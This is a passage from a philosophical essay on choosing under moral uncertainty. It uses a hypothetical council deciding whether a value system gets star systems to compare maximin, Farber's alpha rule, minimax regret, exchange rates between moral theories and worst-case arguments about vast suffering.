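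Appealing to values that can't be compared may not make precautionary rules consistent with other principles of choice either. Boyer-Kassem had objected that Peterson's proof against precautionary rules left out such cases. Stewart (2024), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, extends the proof to cover them. One of his results concerns a rule that allows either of two acts when both are equally likely to cause a catastrophe. Suppose two treaties carry the same risk of war, but one gives V's music a better chance of surviving. The rule allows either treaty, while common sense favours the one better for the music. The council could avoid this by breaking ties with another rule, and Stewart accepts that defenders of precaution might want to. But he also proves a similar result for a precautionary rule that doesn't treat such acts as equally good.

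### Unacceptable outcomes on both sides

In Rawls's thought experiment, one choice leads at worst to a tolerable life and the other might lead to serfdom. In Gardiner's example, the contrast is between a slap on the wrist and being shot. Maximin seems sensible in both cases because it leads to safety. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the minimum it guarantees must also be acceptable.

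The council has no option like that. Including V may lead to prisons on thousands of worlds, which meets the condition about unacceptable alternatives. But excluding V may lead to a long war and the end of a culture, which most people would also find very hard to accept. The condition is met whichever option the council rejects, so it can't show which one to choose. This is similar to Sunstein's argument that a strong precautionary rule forbids every option, although maximin still ranks them. It ranks exclusion first because its worst case is -50 rather than -60, but both worst cases are catastrophic.

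The philosopher Henry Shue applied Rawls's reasoning to climate policy, arguing that ambitious emissions cuts have acceptable costs while weak ones risk the end of civilisation. In *The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change*, Steigleder, Graf Keyserlingk and Richter (2024) agree that climate change could be catastrophic, but they doubt that ambitious cuts are safe. They argue that nobody knows in enough detail what a working energy system without fossil fuels would look like, and that some of the measures needed to build one may carry catastrophic risks of their own.

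They also point out that Rawls's people are all in the same position, each choosing a minimum for themselves. In real decisions, one group may choose a minimum that another group has to live with. If the council excludes V, then V's holders and the people who die in the war are harmed most. If it includes V, future prisoners are harmed most. A council member who calls exclusion "acceptable" may mean only that it is acceptable for the council.

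Gardiner's requirement that threats be realistic doesn't break the tie, because both the prisons and the war are realistic. But the council's judgment about which threats are realistic may decide the result by itself. In the table, the council knows what each option would lead to. Suppose instead that a refusal could lead to the ruinous war the advisers described earlier, which scores -700 on flourishing, and that giving V either share could lead to a conquest by V, which scores -450 on the suffering-focused theory. The worst case for exclusion is now lower than the worst case for either share, so maximin would include V. If the council dismissed the ruinous war as unrealistic but still took the conquest seriously, maximin would exclude V again.

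To dismiss an outcome in this way, the council needs some idea of how probable it is. Sunstein notes this oddity in a footnote, and suggests that Gardiner has in mind cases where people know that one outcome is extremely unlikely but can't assign probabilities to the others. This is a reasonable answer for outcomes as unlikely as an asteroid strike, but it is less helpful for a ruinous war. Members could reasonably disagree about whether the chance of war is 1 in 20 or 1 in 2,000, and the ruling would depend on how low a probability they required before dismissing an outcome.

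### Comparing what is saved with what is lost

Sunstein (2020), in *Maximin*, calls the rule "a terrible idea" for regulation in general but defends it in some circumstances. Two of these are when the worst case is fairly likely, and when it is unlikely but so bad that avoiding it is worth the cost. Cost-benefit analysis would then lead to the same choice, as Harsanyi thought. The more interesting cases are those in which extreme outcomes are more probable than moderately bad ones, or in which nobody can assign probabilities.

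For these cases, Sunstein suggests asking how bad the worst case is compared with other bad outcomes, and what people lose by avoiding it. His 2024 article compares an option whose best and worst outcomes are 10 and -5 with one whose best and worst are 15 and -6. Maximin selects the first. That may be a mistake if 15 is much better than 10 and nobody much minds the difference between -5 and -6. But if that difference is a matter of life and death, maximin looks much more attractive.

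Excluding V has a best score of 20 and a worst score of -50, while giving it the small share has a best score of 60 and a worst score of -60. By excluding V instead of giving it the small share, the council improves the worst case by 10 units but gives up 40 in the best case. With these scores, the case for maximin is weak. It is stronger when the alternative to exclusion is the full share, because excluding V then improves the worst case by 50 units and gives up 80 in the best case.

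A member who holds the suffering-focused theory will ask what those 10 units represent. If they represent 10¹⁷ prisoners, calling the difference small would be monstrous. Sunstein accepts that his method works only if people can say roughly how much worse one outcome is than another, and that they sometimes can't, for example when comparing deaths in a pandemic with the enormous cost of controlling it. The council's comparison is even harder because the two amounts come from different moral theories.

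If the council considers only the worst cases, it might also lose what Sunstein calls "miracles", outcomes as good as the worst cases are bad. V's physicians might found hospitals so good that every other culture copies them, or its composers might create the best music anyone ever hears. The council can't assign probabilities to these outcomes, but it can't assign precise ones to the prisons either. Sunstein thinks people can reasonably choose the option with the better best case when the worst cases are roughly equal. A member who regards -50 and -60 as roughly equal should therefore prefer the small share.

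Sunstein also describes a society that faces many possible catastrophes of unknown probability, along with many lesser disasters whose probabilities are as high as 90 percent. It can remove any of these dangers, but only at great expense. If it follows maximin, it spends so much on the possible catastrophes that it has nothing left for the lesser disasters that are very likely. The council could face a similar problem, because V is presumably not the only group with an alarming doctrine. If the council excludes every group that might conceivably commit an atrocity, it will have to enforce dozens of exclusions, and each of them could start a war.

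### Giving the worst case extra weight

People who reject maximin can still think the council should be cautious. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023), also by Buchak, distinguishes two reasons for caution. *Ambiguity aversion* means that when people can't assign sharp probabilities, they decide as if the probabilities were unfavourable. *Risk avoidance* means giving worse outcomes extra weight even when the probabilities are known exactly.

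Sunstein's urn example shows the difference between aversion to ambiguity and aversion to risk. The urn contains 250 balls, and a player wins $1,000 for drawing a blue ball and loses $1,000 for drawing a green one. A player who is averse to ambiguity may refuse the bet because the urn could be mostly green, but might accept if shown that it held slightly more blue balls than green. A player who is strongly averse to risk would refuse even then, because losing $1,000 matters more to them than winning it.

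The two reasons can lead the council to different treaties. If it is averse to ambiguity, it uses the top of each range, a 40 percent chance of war and a 60 percent chance of prisons. If it counts each disaster as a loss of 100 units, it excludes V. But suppose a study of V's courts narrows the range for prisons to between 10 and 20 percent. The council now expects to lose at most 20 units by including V and as many as 40 by excluding it, so it includes V. Risk avoidance doesn't depend on ignorance in this way. If the prisons would be much worse than the war, a risk-avoidant council might exclude V even after the study.

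Buchak argues that risk avoidance is the better foundation for precaution because it identifies the ethical facts that supporters of precaution ought to care about. This seems right in V's case, because people who want to protect V's future prisoners worry about how terrible the prisons would be, and would still worry if they knew the exact probability.

Buchak thinks a reasonable person who wants to avoid risk can give the worse half of the possible outcomes about five times as much weight as the better half, but not much more. She rejects maximin as unreasonable because it gives all the weight to the worst outcome.

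Her argument for being cautious on other people's behalf starts from ordinary practice. A carpool driver who discovers that the back seatbelts are broken needs the passengers' permission to drive anyway, but not to make them late by repairing the belts. The council has no option like repairing the belts, because including V puts its future prisoners at risk without their consent, and excluding V does the same to the people who would die in a war.

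The legal scholar Daniel Farber has proposed a simpler way to be cautious without ignoring good outcomes. Farber (2012), in *Uncertainty*, suggests that decision-makers identify the best and worst outcomes that are plausible enough to consider, and then decide how pessimistic to be. The number α, between 0 and 1, is the weight that they give to the worst outcome:

**value of an option = α × worst outcome + (1 − α) × best outcome**

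If α is 1, the rule is the same as maximin. If α is 0.7, the small share is worth 0.7 × (-60) + 0.3 × 60, or -24. The table gives the results for several values of α.

| α | Exclude V | Small share | Full share | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | -50 | -60 | -100 | Exclusion |
| 0.9 | -43 | -48 | -80 | Exclusion |
| 0.7 | -29 | -24 | -40 | Small share |
| 0.3 | -1 | 24 | 40 | Full share |

Exclusion wins only if α is above 0.8. The small share wins between 0.5 and 0.8, and the full share wins below 0.5.

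In some decisions, the exact value of α hardly matters. Farber considers an optimist about climate change who gives the worst case a weight of only 0.01. If the worst case is the collapse of the world economy, at a cost of $1,000 trillion, and the best case is a $1 trillion benefit from warming, the net weighted cost of doing nothing is about $9 trillion, so even the optimist should spend a lot on cutting emissions. Nanotechnology is different because it might lead to new cancer treatments and clean water for everyone, as well as to serious harm. Farber would restrict some of its uses and pay for safety research, but he wouldn't stop its development.

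V is more like nanotechnology, because the best outcomes matter and the answer changes with α. Farber intends α as a measure of optimism or pessimism, but in the council's table it also weights the moral theories. The worst figure for every option comes from the suffering-focused theory and the best from the flourishing theory, so a member who sets α at 0.9 gives the suffering-focused theory nine times as much weight as the other. Members should therefore set α higher the more convincing they find the suffering-focused theory, however cheerful or gloomy they are.

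We can apply Buchak's weights to the table in a similar way, although she designed them for uncertainty about facts. If the council has equal confidence in the two theories and is nearly as cautious as she thinks reasonable, the worst figures get about 82 percent of the weight. Exclusion then scores about -37, slightly better than the small share at about -38. If the council is equally cautious but its confidence in the suffering-focused theory falls to 40 percent, the worst figures get about 72 percent of the weight, and the small share scores higher. Under maximin, the council would exclude V even if its confidence in that theory were 1 percent.

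### A case that meets the conditions

Suppose forty people hold a value system called W. They want a distant star system where they can create a new kind of mind, and nobody has any idea whether such minds would live happily or in constant agony. The process can't be stopped once it begins. W's holders are mildly curious about the result, but they have other interests, own no weapons, and have said they will accept a refusal. If the council refuses, the future is worth 60 units on both theories. If it agrees, the future may be worth 61 on both theories or -1,000 on both.

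Maximin is justified here because nobody can estimate the chance of agony, one extra unit hardly matters, and the worst outcome is unacceptable. A refusal also leaves everyone with a future they can live with. Farber's rule gives the same answer unless α is below about 0.001, so the council doesn't need to agree on how pessimistic to be. Maximin still saves the council from inventing a probability, though Harsanyi might say that the agreement between the two rules makes maximin unnecessary.

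With V, the council has evidence about how likely the dangers are, and exclusion could mean losing 80 units of flourishing rather than one. V's holders are a tenth of humanity and may fight. If the council wants to exclude them because of the worst case, it has to explain why that case should get more than 80 percent of the weight, and why exclusion is the safe choice when it could lead to war.

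## Comparing the two errors by minimax regret

Maximin excluded V because exclusion's worst score is 10 units better than the small share's, regardless of the 40 units of flourishing that exclusion gives up. A council that wants to count both losses can instead compare how large a mistake each ruling would be if it turned out to be wrong.

In decision theory, an option's *regret* is how far it falls short of the best option available in the same circumstances. *Minimax regret* picks the option whose largest regret is smallest. The statistician Leonard Savage proposed it in 1951, a year after Abraham Wald's work on minimax rules. *Regret-Minimizing Project Choice* (2023) lists game theory and machine learning among the fields that have used it since.

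Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, explain why minimax regret appeals to people who plan power stations. A planner may not know whether homes will use hydrogen or electric heating in 2040. Suppose, with illustrative figures added to their example, that building many stations costs £10 billion either way. Building few costs £14 billion if heating is electric, because of shortages, and £7 billion if it uses hydrogen. Hydrogen would also require £20 billion of pipes, whatever the planner builds. Minimising the worst total cost then favours few stations, at £27 billion rather than £30 billion. Without the pipes, it would favour many, at £10 billion rather than £14 billion. Minimax regret favours many in both cases, because the largest regret is £3 billion for many stations and £4 billion for few.

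The council had the same problem with maximin, whose result changed when we subtracted 100 from every flourishing score. Regret stays the same because the subtraction lowers the best score and all the others equally.

### The regret table

Subtracting each option's score from the best one in its column gives the regrets.

| Option | Regret on the flourishing theory | Regret on the suffering-focused theory | Largest regret |
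|---|---|---|---|
| Exclude V | 100 − 20 = 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Small share | 100 − 60 = 40 | −50 − (−60) = 10 | 40 |
| Full share | 0 | −50 − (−100) = 50 | 50 |

Minimax regret favors the small share because its worst-case shortfall from the best option is the smallest of the three, even though it isn't the best option on either theory.

The result holds under some changes to the figures. If the full share scored -1,000 on the suffering-focused theory, its regret would rise to 950 and the small share would still be the best option. But the small share is best only if it leads to much less cruelty than the full one. If V's holders could use 1 percent of the stars to build prisons so vast that both shares scored -1,000, both would have a regret of 950, and the council should exclude V.

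### When the columns are moral theories

Savage's columns were states of the world, such as electric or hydrogen heating. The planner measures both in pounds and will eventually find out which one happened. The council may never find out which moral theory is correct, so its "regret" measures how bad a mistake would be, whether or not anyone discovers it, and doesn't predict how anyone will feel.

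The units are a bigger difficulty. A billion pounds is the same amount in every scenario, but 40 units of flourishing and 50 units on the suffering-focused theory come from separate scales. The small share beat the full share only because we assumed the units were equal.

In a close formal parallel from computer science, *Regret Minimizing Equilibria and Mechanisms for Games with Strict Type Uncertainty* (2012) describes using minimax regret when someone's preferences are only partly known. Each column is a set of preferences the person might have, and an imaginary adversary picks the one under which the decision looks worst. A common scale is easier to believe in here, though, because the columns are all guesses about one person.

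Philosophers seem to have written little about using minimax regret for moral uncertainty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* doesn't include it in its survey of rules. *Acceptable risk under moral uncertainty* (van de Poel, 2025) includes maximin in its comparison of rules, but not minimax regret. So most of the arguments relevant to the council's use of the rule come from debates about other rules.

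Those debates distinguish two ways of comparing theories, which *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) defines formally. A *level comparison* is between how good an option is on one theory and how good some option is on another. A *unit comparison* is between the size of a gain on one theory and the size of a gain on another. Maximin needs level comparisons because it requires judging that -60 on one theory is worse than 20 on the other. Minimax regret needs only unit comparisons, so the council no longer has to justify where it put the zeros, but it does have to justify an *exchange rate*, the number of units on one theory that count as one unit on the other.

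### How much the exchange rate matters

Suppose one unit on the suffering-focused theory is worth *k* units of flourishing. The table uses *k* = 1. For any other value, we multiply the regrets in the suffering-focused column by *k* and compare again.

| *k* | Exclude V | Small share | Full share | Smallest largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 80 | 40 | 25 | Full share |
| 1 | 80 | 40 | 50 | Small share |
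| 6 | 80 | 60 | 300 | Small share |
| 10 | 80 | 100 | 500 | Exclusion |

Minimax regret favors the full share when *k* is below 0.8, because the full share's regret of 50*k* is less than 40. It favors exclusion when *k* is above 8, because the small share's regret of 10*k* is more than 80. Between those values, it favors the small share.

That is a tenfold range, so the council doesn't need an exact rate. A member who thinks *k* is 1 and a member who thinks it is 7 can vote for the same treaty. But people's estimates of how bad torture is may differ by a factor of a thousand, and no treaty is best across a range that wide.

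*Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty* (Makins, 2025) distinguishes two reasons why an exchange rate between moral theories is hard to find. The *reference problem* is that "moral value" may mean different things in two theories, such as one about duties and one about good outcomes. The *scale problem* arises even when the meaning is the same, because each theory's scores form an interval scale, like temperature, which does not fix the size of the unit.

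### Rates based on something both theories value

The philosopher Christian Tarsney argues in *Intertheoretic Value Comparison* that some theories have enough in common to fix an exchange rate between them. In his example, Clara is certain that pleasure is good, but she divides her confidence between a theory that values only pleasure and one that also values beauty for its own sake. Since she has no doubts about how much a unit of pleasure is worth, she can use it as the common unit. She can then use the second theory to measure the value of beauty in units of pleasure.

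The council could try this with suffering, which is bad on both of its theories. Suppose that on the flourishing theory a year of torture is as bad as a year of happiness is good, and that on the suffering-focused theory it is ten times as bad as a year of happiness is good. If the council assumes that the theories agree about how bad torture is, the suffering-focused theory gives happiness a tenth of the value that the flourishing theory gives it. If the council assumes instead that they agree about how good happiness is, the suffering-focused theory treats torture as ten times as bad as the flourishing theory does, and every number in its column is ten times larger than on the first assumption. If *k* is 1 on the first assumption, which leads to the small share, it is 10 on the second, which leads to exclusion.

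MacAskill and colleagues find the same ambiguity in prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off. Compared with utilitarianism, it could involve extra concern for the worse-off or less concern for the better-off. They also show that the two theories can agree on a ratio without having a common unit. On both, saving two people in identical circumstances is twice as good as saving one. But the value of saving one person can't serve as a common unit, because the exchange rate between the theories would then depend on who is saved. On one version of prioritarianism, for example, a lifetime's value is the square root of the years lived. Giving nine more years to someone who has lived for 16 is then worth 9 units on the utilitarian theory and 1 on the prioritarian one (√25 − √16), so one prioritarian unit would equal 9 utilitarian units. For someone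 who has lived for 64 years, the figures are 9 and about 0.54, so one prioritarian unit would equal about 17 utilitarian units.

Tarsney claims only that comparison is sometimes possible, and his method works best when someone is sure about the value they use as the common unit. *Normative Uncertainty Without Unjustified Value Comparison* (Aboodi 2022) helps explain when that happens. One of its characters, Inti, wants to eat a fish but has conflicting intuitions about animal suffering. She keeps the disappointment of missing lunch fixed at -1 and judges that eating the fish would be worth 1 if animal suffering is negligible and -6 if it counts like human suffering. Another character, Extani, can't decide between the theories of W. D. Ross and Peter Singer. He has no such fixed point, because neither philosopher built his theory with the other's units in mind.

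A council member drawn to both theories resembles Inti and could reasonably settle on a rate. If half the members hold one theory and half hold the other, the council as a whole is more like Extani. It could ask the undecided members, who at least understand both sides, for their rates. Makins similarly suggests that individuals ask how much they would want each option if a given theory were true. But collecting the undecided members' rates would not show that those rates were correct, or why anyone else should accept them.

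### Giving each theory equal say

If the theories don't supply a rate, the council could choose one that treats them equally. The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed *normalisation by range*, which treats the gap between the best and worst options as the same size on every theory. The gap is 80 on the flourishing theory and 50 on the suffering-focused one, so *k* would be 80 ÷ 50, or 1.6, and the small share would win. Each regret then becomes the same fraction as a concession measured from the lowest available scores.

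Lockhart compares his principle to an election in which everyone's vote counts equally, however strongly they feel. Andrew Sepielli replies that theories, unlike people, can't be treated unfairly. If a theory implies that little is at stake, scaling up its stakes to match another theory's misrepresents it. MacAskill and colleagues accept this as an objection to claims about how theories really compare. But they think giving two theories equal say is still a sensible aim when there is no fact about how they compare, because neither theory's stakes can then be called higher.

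They also argue that normalising by range doesn't achieve equal say. In their example, Sophie has 1 percent confidence in a theory on which every lie is absolutely wrong, and the rest in a form of utilitarianism on which the worst possible act forces 10 billion people to live in agony. Equalising the ranges makes one lie on the first theory as bad as that worst act on the second. Sophie therefore shouldn't lie to a murderer at the door to save her family, even if her confidence in the first theory falls to one in a hundred million.

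Their alternative, *variance voting*, gives every theory's scores the same variance, which is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean. A theory that sorts nearly all acts into "fine" and "terrible" has a large variance for its range, so equalising variances reduces its influence. For the council's three options, this method makes *k* about 1.5, close to Lockhart's rate, and leads to the same treaty.

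MacAskill and colleagues support variance voting with a geometric argument. A theory on which all options are equally good has no influence on a decision. They measure any other theory's influence by its distance from the nearest theory of that kind, which depends only on its variance. Someone who measured influence differently could reject the argument.

The council also has to decide which options to include in the calculation. Lockhart's principle uses the options in the decision at hand, so the rate between the same two theories changes from one decision to the next. As Tarsney points out, this can lead someone to knowingly choose a course of action that is worse than another on every theory they take seriously. Including all possible options would keep the rate constant, but theories such as classical utilitarianism have no best or worst possible option, and so no range. Variance works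 for some of these theories, but only if someone decides how much weight to give each of infinitely many possible options. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it isn't obvious that anyone can do this without being arbitrary.

### Doing without comparison

Other philosophers think the search for an exchange rate is hopeless. In 2014, Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman defended *My Favourite Theory*, a rule that needs no such rate, under which people follow whichever moral theory they find most credible. Under this rule, the council would exclude V if it had more confidence in the suffering-focused theory, and would otherwise grant the full share. It would never choose the small share, which is second best on both theories.

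Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, still finds exchange rates arbitrary, for example between total and average utilitarianism. If a unit of average wellbeing counts the same as a unit of total wellbeing, average utilitarianism hardly ever affects a decision. Every other rate seems just as arbitrary and even less plausible.

But he now rejects My Favourite Theory. Suppose that someone has equal confidence in two theories and knows that a new argument will soon raise their confidence in one of them to 60 percent. They will then choose between an option that scores 5 on the newly favoured theory and 1 on the other, and an option that scores 4 on both. My Favourite Theory selects the first. Before the argument arrives, that plan has an expected score of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1, or 3.4, on either theory, while planning to choose the second option has an expected score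 of 4 on both. My Favourite Theory therefore leads to a plan that is worse on every theory the person takes seriously, and this criticism doesn't require comparing one theory with another. Gustafsson extends it to variance normalisation.

Minimax regret avoids the trap in this example if the units are roughly equal. Choosing the 4s risks falling short by 1, while the other option risks falling short by 3. But this comparison uses an exchange rate, which is what Gustafsson objected to.

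MacAskill and colleagues also consider a bolder answer, that there is one scale of moral value and every theory places options on it. Van de Poel replies that even if such a scale exists, that isn't enough to determine which numbers to put in the table. The council has the same problem with *k*. It should probably publish a range and the reasons for it. If the range lies between 0.8 and 8, the council has an answer. If the range is much wider, the council can't use minimax regret to decide, and giving an exact figure would hide this.

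### Options that nobody chooses

Even with an agreed exchange rate, the verdict can depend on options that the council rejects. Suppose somebody proposes giving V a fifth of the star systems and paying for new temples and music schools across all of them. This fourth treaty scores 150 on the flourishing theory and -160 on the suffering-focused one. Its regret on the suffering-focused theory is 110, so the council rejects it. But the best flourishing score is now 150, which raises the flourishing regret of every other option by 50. The small share's largest regret rises to 90, while the full share's stays at 50, so the council should now grant V the full share.

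With normalisation by range, even a hopeless proposal can have this effect, as it could when the baseline was the lowest score on each theory. Suppose the fourth treaty gives V almost everything and scores 20 on the flourishing theory, no better than exclusion, and -1,050 on the suffering-focused theory, far worse than exclusion. Adding it changes nothing in the original units. But it widens the suffering-focused range from 50 to 1,000, so the full share's regret of 50 goes from the whole range to a twentieth of it.

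| Options on the table | Exclude V | Small share | Full share | Fourth treaty | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original three | 80 | 40 | 50 | – | Small share |
| With (150, -160) | 130 | 90 | 50 | 110 | Full share |
| Original three, normalised by range | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | – | Small share |
| With (20, -1,050), normalised by range | 1 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 1 | Full share |

Variance voting has the same weakness if the council calculates the variance from the options it is considering. Adding the second proposal lowers *k* from about 1.5 to about 0.08, and the full share wins.

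The statistician Herman Chernoff objected to minimax regret on these grounds in 1954. He argued that the best of four options should still be the best when one of the other three becomes unavailable. Here, the full share is the best of the four options but not of the original three. If the council could choose only between the two shares, they would tie, because the small share would fall short by 40 on the flourishing theory and the full share by 40 on the suffering-focused one. Among the original three, the small share therefore beats the full share only because exclusion is also available, even though exclusion loses to both.

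With three theories, comparing options in pairs can produce a cycle in which each option loses to another, as Anderson and Zachary note. Suppose treaty A scores 0, 1 and 3 on the three theories, B scores 3, 0 and 1, and C scores 1, 3 and 0. A can fall short of B by 3, but B can fall short of A by only 2, so B wins. By the same reasoning, C beats B and A beats C.

The best defence is that regret is supposed to depend on what else was possible. A doctor who saves 60 patients has little to regret if the best treatment could have saved only 65, but a great deal to regret if it could have saved 150. The economist Jörg Stoye has made this defence precise with eight conditions that only minimax regret satisfies. As Anderson and Zachary explain, one of them allows a rejected option to change the decision only if it does better than every existing option in at least one column. The treaty with the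 music schools meets this condition, because it makes 150 units of flourishing attainable. The treaty that gives V almost everything doesn't, so it can't change the decision under plain minimax regret. Normalising by range therefore removes one of the safeguards that make minimax regret defensible.

Stoye's conditions explain the rule's behaviour, but that behaviour can still do harm. The council would reject the treaty with the music schools because of the suffering it would cause, so it is odd to judge the small share by how much less flourishing it brings than that treaty. Anderson and Zachary also warn that when firms compete for a contract, a firm could submit a project merely to influence the choice among the others. V's supporters could do the same with treaties. The council should at least require every proposal to be feasible and close the list before anyone calculates regrets. It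 should then repeat the calculation, removing each losing option in turn. For the original three, removing exclusion produces the tie, so the case for the small share over the full one is weaker than it appears from the figures of 40 and 50.

### Weighing the regrets by credence

Minimax regret doesn't depend on how likely each theory is to be correct. The main alternative, which MacAskill and colleagues call *maximising expected choiceworthiness*, applies expected utility to moral theories, using the council's confidence, or *credence*, in each theory as its probability.

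If *p* is the credence in the suffering-focused theory and *k* is 1, the totals are:

- **Exclude V:** 20(1 − *p*) − 50*p* = 20 − 70*p*
- **Small share:** 60(1 − *p*) − 60*p* = 60 − 120*p*
- **Full share:** 100(1 − *p*) − 100*p* = 100 − 200*p*

The full share has the highest total when *p* is below 0.5, the small share between 0.5 and 0.8, and exclusion above 0.8.

Anderson and Zachary point out that choosing the lowest expected cost is the same as choosing the lowest expected regret. Both rules can therefore start from the regret table, and they differ only in whether the council averages the regrets in each row or looks at the largest. If the council averages them and *k* is fixed, a new option can't change the order of the existing ones, because it adds the same amount to each one's expected regret. The treaty with the music schools might rank first, but the other three options would stay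 in the same order.

Averaging still requires an exchange rate. If *k* isn't 1, the result depends on *k* multiplied by the odds that the suffering-focused theory is correct, *p* ÷ (1 − *p*). The full share wins when this product is below 1, the small share when it is between 1 and 4, and exclusion when it is above 4. A member who thinks the suffering-focused theory is unlikely but its units are large can therefore reach the same answer as one who thinks the reverse.

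Hänni and Popper (2023), in *Constraints on rational decision-making under moral uncertainty*, argue that any rational procedure for a single decision must amount to maximising a weighted sum of this kind. They rely on a theorem by Harsanyi, who had used it to defend utilitarianism. Savage also published conditions in 1954 under which a rational person maximises expected utility, so someone who uses minimax regret has to reject one of them. Chernoff's example suggests that it is the condition that options that are not chosen should not affect the choice, since minimax regret lets them do so.

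### Whether to ignore credences

A council that represents all of humanity has some reason not to assign credences to moral theories, since the group with the most seats would probably give its own theory the highest credence. Anderson and Zachary similarly note that public bodies can avoid suspicion of favouritism by using a clear procedure without probabilities.

Minimax regret may also make a decision easier to justify. Van de Poel objects that a government which chose a lockdown by maximising expected choiceworthiness could say little more than that its calculation gave the highest total. It couldn't explain to a bankrupt shopkeeper why the shop had to close by citing credences of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. Under minimax regret, the council could give both sides a moral reason for the small share, which is that each of the other rulings risked a larger mistake. It could tell V's holders that their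 culture would survive, and their opponents that the worst punishments would be confined to 1 percent of the stars.

However, the same example shows what can happen when nobody weighs the theories. Van de Poel scores three lockdown policies on a utilitarian theory, a theory of social justice and a libertarian one. He uses them to show that maximin lets the libertarian theory decide, although its credence is only 0.2. Minimax regret wasn't one of his rules, but his scores give these regrets:

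| Policy | Utilitarian (credence 0.3) | Social justice (0.5) | Libertarian (0.2) | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No lockdown | 20 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Partial lockdown | 0 | 30 | 55 | 55 |
| Full lockdown | 30 | 0 | 60 | 60 |

Minimax regret also selects no lockdown, again because of the libertarian column. Without that column, the partial and full lockdowns would tie at 30 and no lockdown would come last. Maximising expected choiceworthiness selects the full lockdown.

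Minimax regret gives a theory that almost nobody believes the same influence as one with a credence of 0.2, which does deserve some attention. Szabo and colleagues describe a firefighting robot that must choose between two rooms. The left room is better by 1 unit on a utilitarian theory, and the right room is better by 9,000 on a theory of absolute duties. The robot's designers give the second theory a credence of only 1 percent, yet under expected choiceworthiness the robot goes right. If that credence fell below about 1 in 9,000, the robot would go left under expected choiceworthiness, but under minimax regret it would still go right, even at a credence of one in a billion.

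Szabo and colleagues prefer rules such as choosing the option with the highest median score, weighting each theory by its credence. One extreme theory can't move a median very far. But with only two theories, the weighted median is the score from whichever theory has more than half the credence, so the council would be back to following its favourite theory.

The council can't avoid judging credibility even if it uses minimax regret, because somebody has to decide which theories get a column. V's holders could ask for a column for their own doctrine, on which leaving wrongdoers unpunished is a terrible evil. Suppose that exclusion scores -1,000 on this theory, the small share -900 and the full share 0. The largest regrets are then 1,000, 900 and 50, so minimax regret gives V the full share. If the council refused to add the column because the doctrine isn't credible, it would be using credences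 after all, treating one theory as certainly false and giving all the others equal standing. Anderson and Zachary similarly complain that planners often replace arbitrary probabilities with an equally arbitrary choice of scenarios.

They also describe a way of using rough probabilities, which the council could adapt. Members would agree on a range for *p*, work out each option's expected regret across that range, and choose the option whose highest expected regret is smallest. This method is the same as maximising expected choiceworthiness if the range is a single number, and the same as minimax regret if the range runs from 0 to 1. The table gives the highest expected regrets when *k* is 1.

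| Credence in the suffering-focused theory | Exclude V | Small share | Full share | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.5 | 72 | 37 | 25 | Full share |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 56 | 31 | 35 | Small share |
| 0.85 to 0.99 | 12 | 14.5 | 49.5 | Exclusion |

This seems better than either extreme. Members who can't agree on a credence may still agree that it lies between 0.3 and 0.7, and a theory that everyone finds barely credible no longer has as much influence as one that most people accept. The method gives less protection against very high stakes. If *k* is 1,000 and members agree that *p* is between 0.01 and 0.05, the highest expected regrets are about 79 for exclusion, 538 for the small share and 2,500 for the full share. The council would exclude V because of a theory that all its members think is probably false.

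## Handling tiny probabilities of vast suffering

If the stakes are high enough, a moral theory that every council member doubts can still decide the ruling, and so can an event that every member considers extremely unlikely. So far, the council's calculations have involved fairly likely dangers, such as a 10 to 60 percent chance of large-scale prisons. Some members may worry more about something much less likely but much worse.

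### The worst-case argument

A *worst-case argument* rejects an option because of its worst possible outcome, however improbable that outcome is. Against V, it might go like this:

1. If V gets a share, its holders might one day conquer everyone else and build prisons at every star, at a loss of a trillion units.
2. Nobody can rule this out, so the chance is at least one in a billion.
3. The expected loss is therefore at least 1,000 units, a billionth of a trillion.
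4. No other difference between the council's options is larger than 80 units.
5. The council should therefore exclude V.

The example's own figures can produce a loss of a trillion units. Suppose the full share's 50 units of extra harm come from prisons at one star in a billion, across a tenth of the settled cosmos. Prisons at every star in the settled cosmos would then cause a loss of 500 billion units, and doubling their size would bring it to a trillion.

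This argument takes probabilities into account, so a member who rejected maximin for ignoring them could still accept it. The second step is the weakest, because being unable to rule something out isn't evidence that its chance is as high as one in a billion. If the chance were one in a trillion, the expected loss would be only 1 unit. But anyone making the argument can then imagine prisoners who suffer a thousand times as intensely, which brings the expected loss back to 1,000.

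The bigger problem is that the same argument works against almost any value system. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* describes how people could unintentionally cause suffering on a cosmic scale by running enormous computations on minds that can suffer, simulating evolution in detail, or spreading wildlife to other planets without considering what the animals would go through. A group that loves science or nature could do these things with good intentions. A kinder doctrine would not rule out deliberate cruelty either, since the survey about creating a hell suggests that most large groups include some people who want endless punishment.

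Nobody can prove that any of these dangers has less than a one-in-a-billion chance of occurring. If the council applies the argument consistently, it will exclude nearly every value system, including those of its own members.

### From exclusion to extinction

If everyone is excluded, space stays empty, which scores zero in the council's table. But someone could still leave Earth in secret and found a cruel civilisation, and the only way to remove that danger completely would be to make sure that nobody was left who could do this.

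R. N. Smart's *Negative Utilitarianism* (1958) describes a similar conclusion. Smart was responding to Karl Popper, who had proposed aiming for the least avoidable suffering rather than the greatest happiness. Smart imagined a ruler with a weapon that could kill all of humanity instantly and painlessly. Using it would reduce suffering, because everyone alive would otherwise suffer at least a little before dying naturally. Under strict negative utilitarianism, which holds that only minimising suffering matters, the ruler would have a duty to use the weapon, which Smart considered plainly wicked.

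Popper had two further principles, that we should tolerate the tolerant and that there should be no tyranny, which seem to forbid using the weapon. Smart replied that the case for such principles rests on their effects, such as preventing the misery that tyranny eventually causes, and that tyranny could cause no misery once everyone was dead. But he accepted that negative utilitarianism has some advantages in politics, because people agree more readily about evils than about goods. The council's members might similarly agree to ban torture long before they agree on how to use space.

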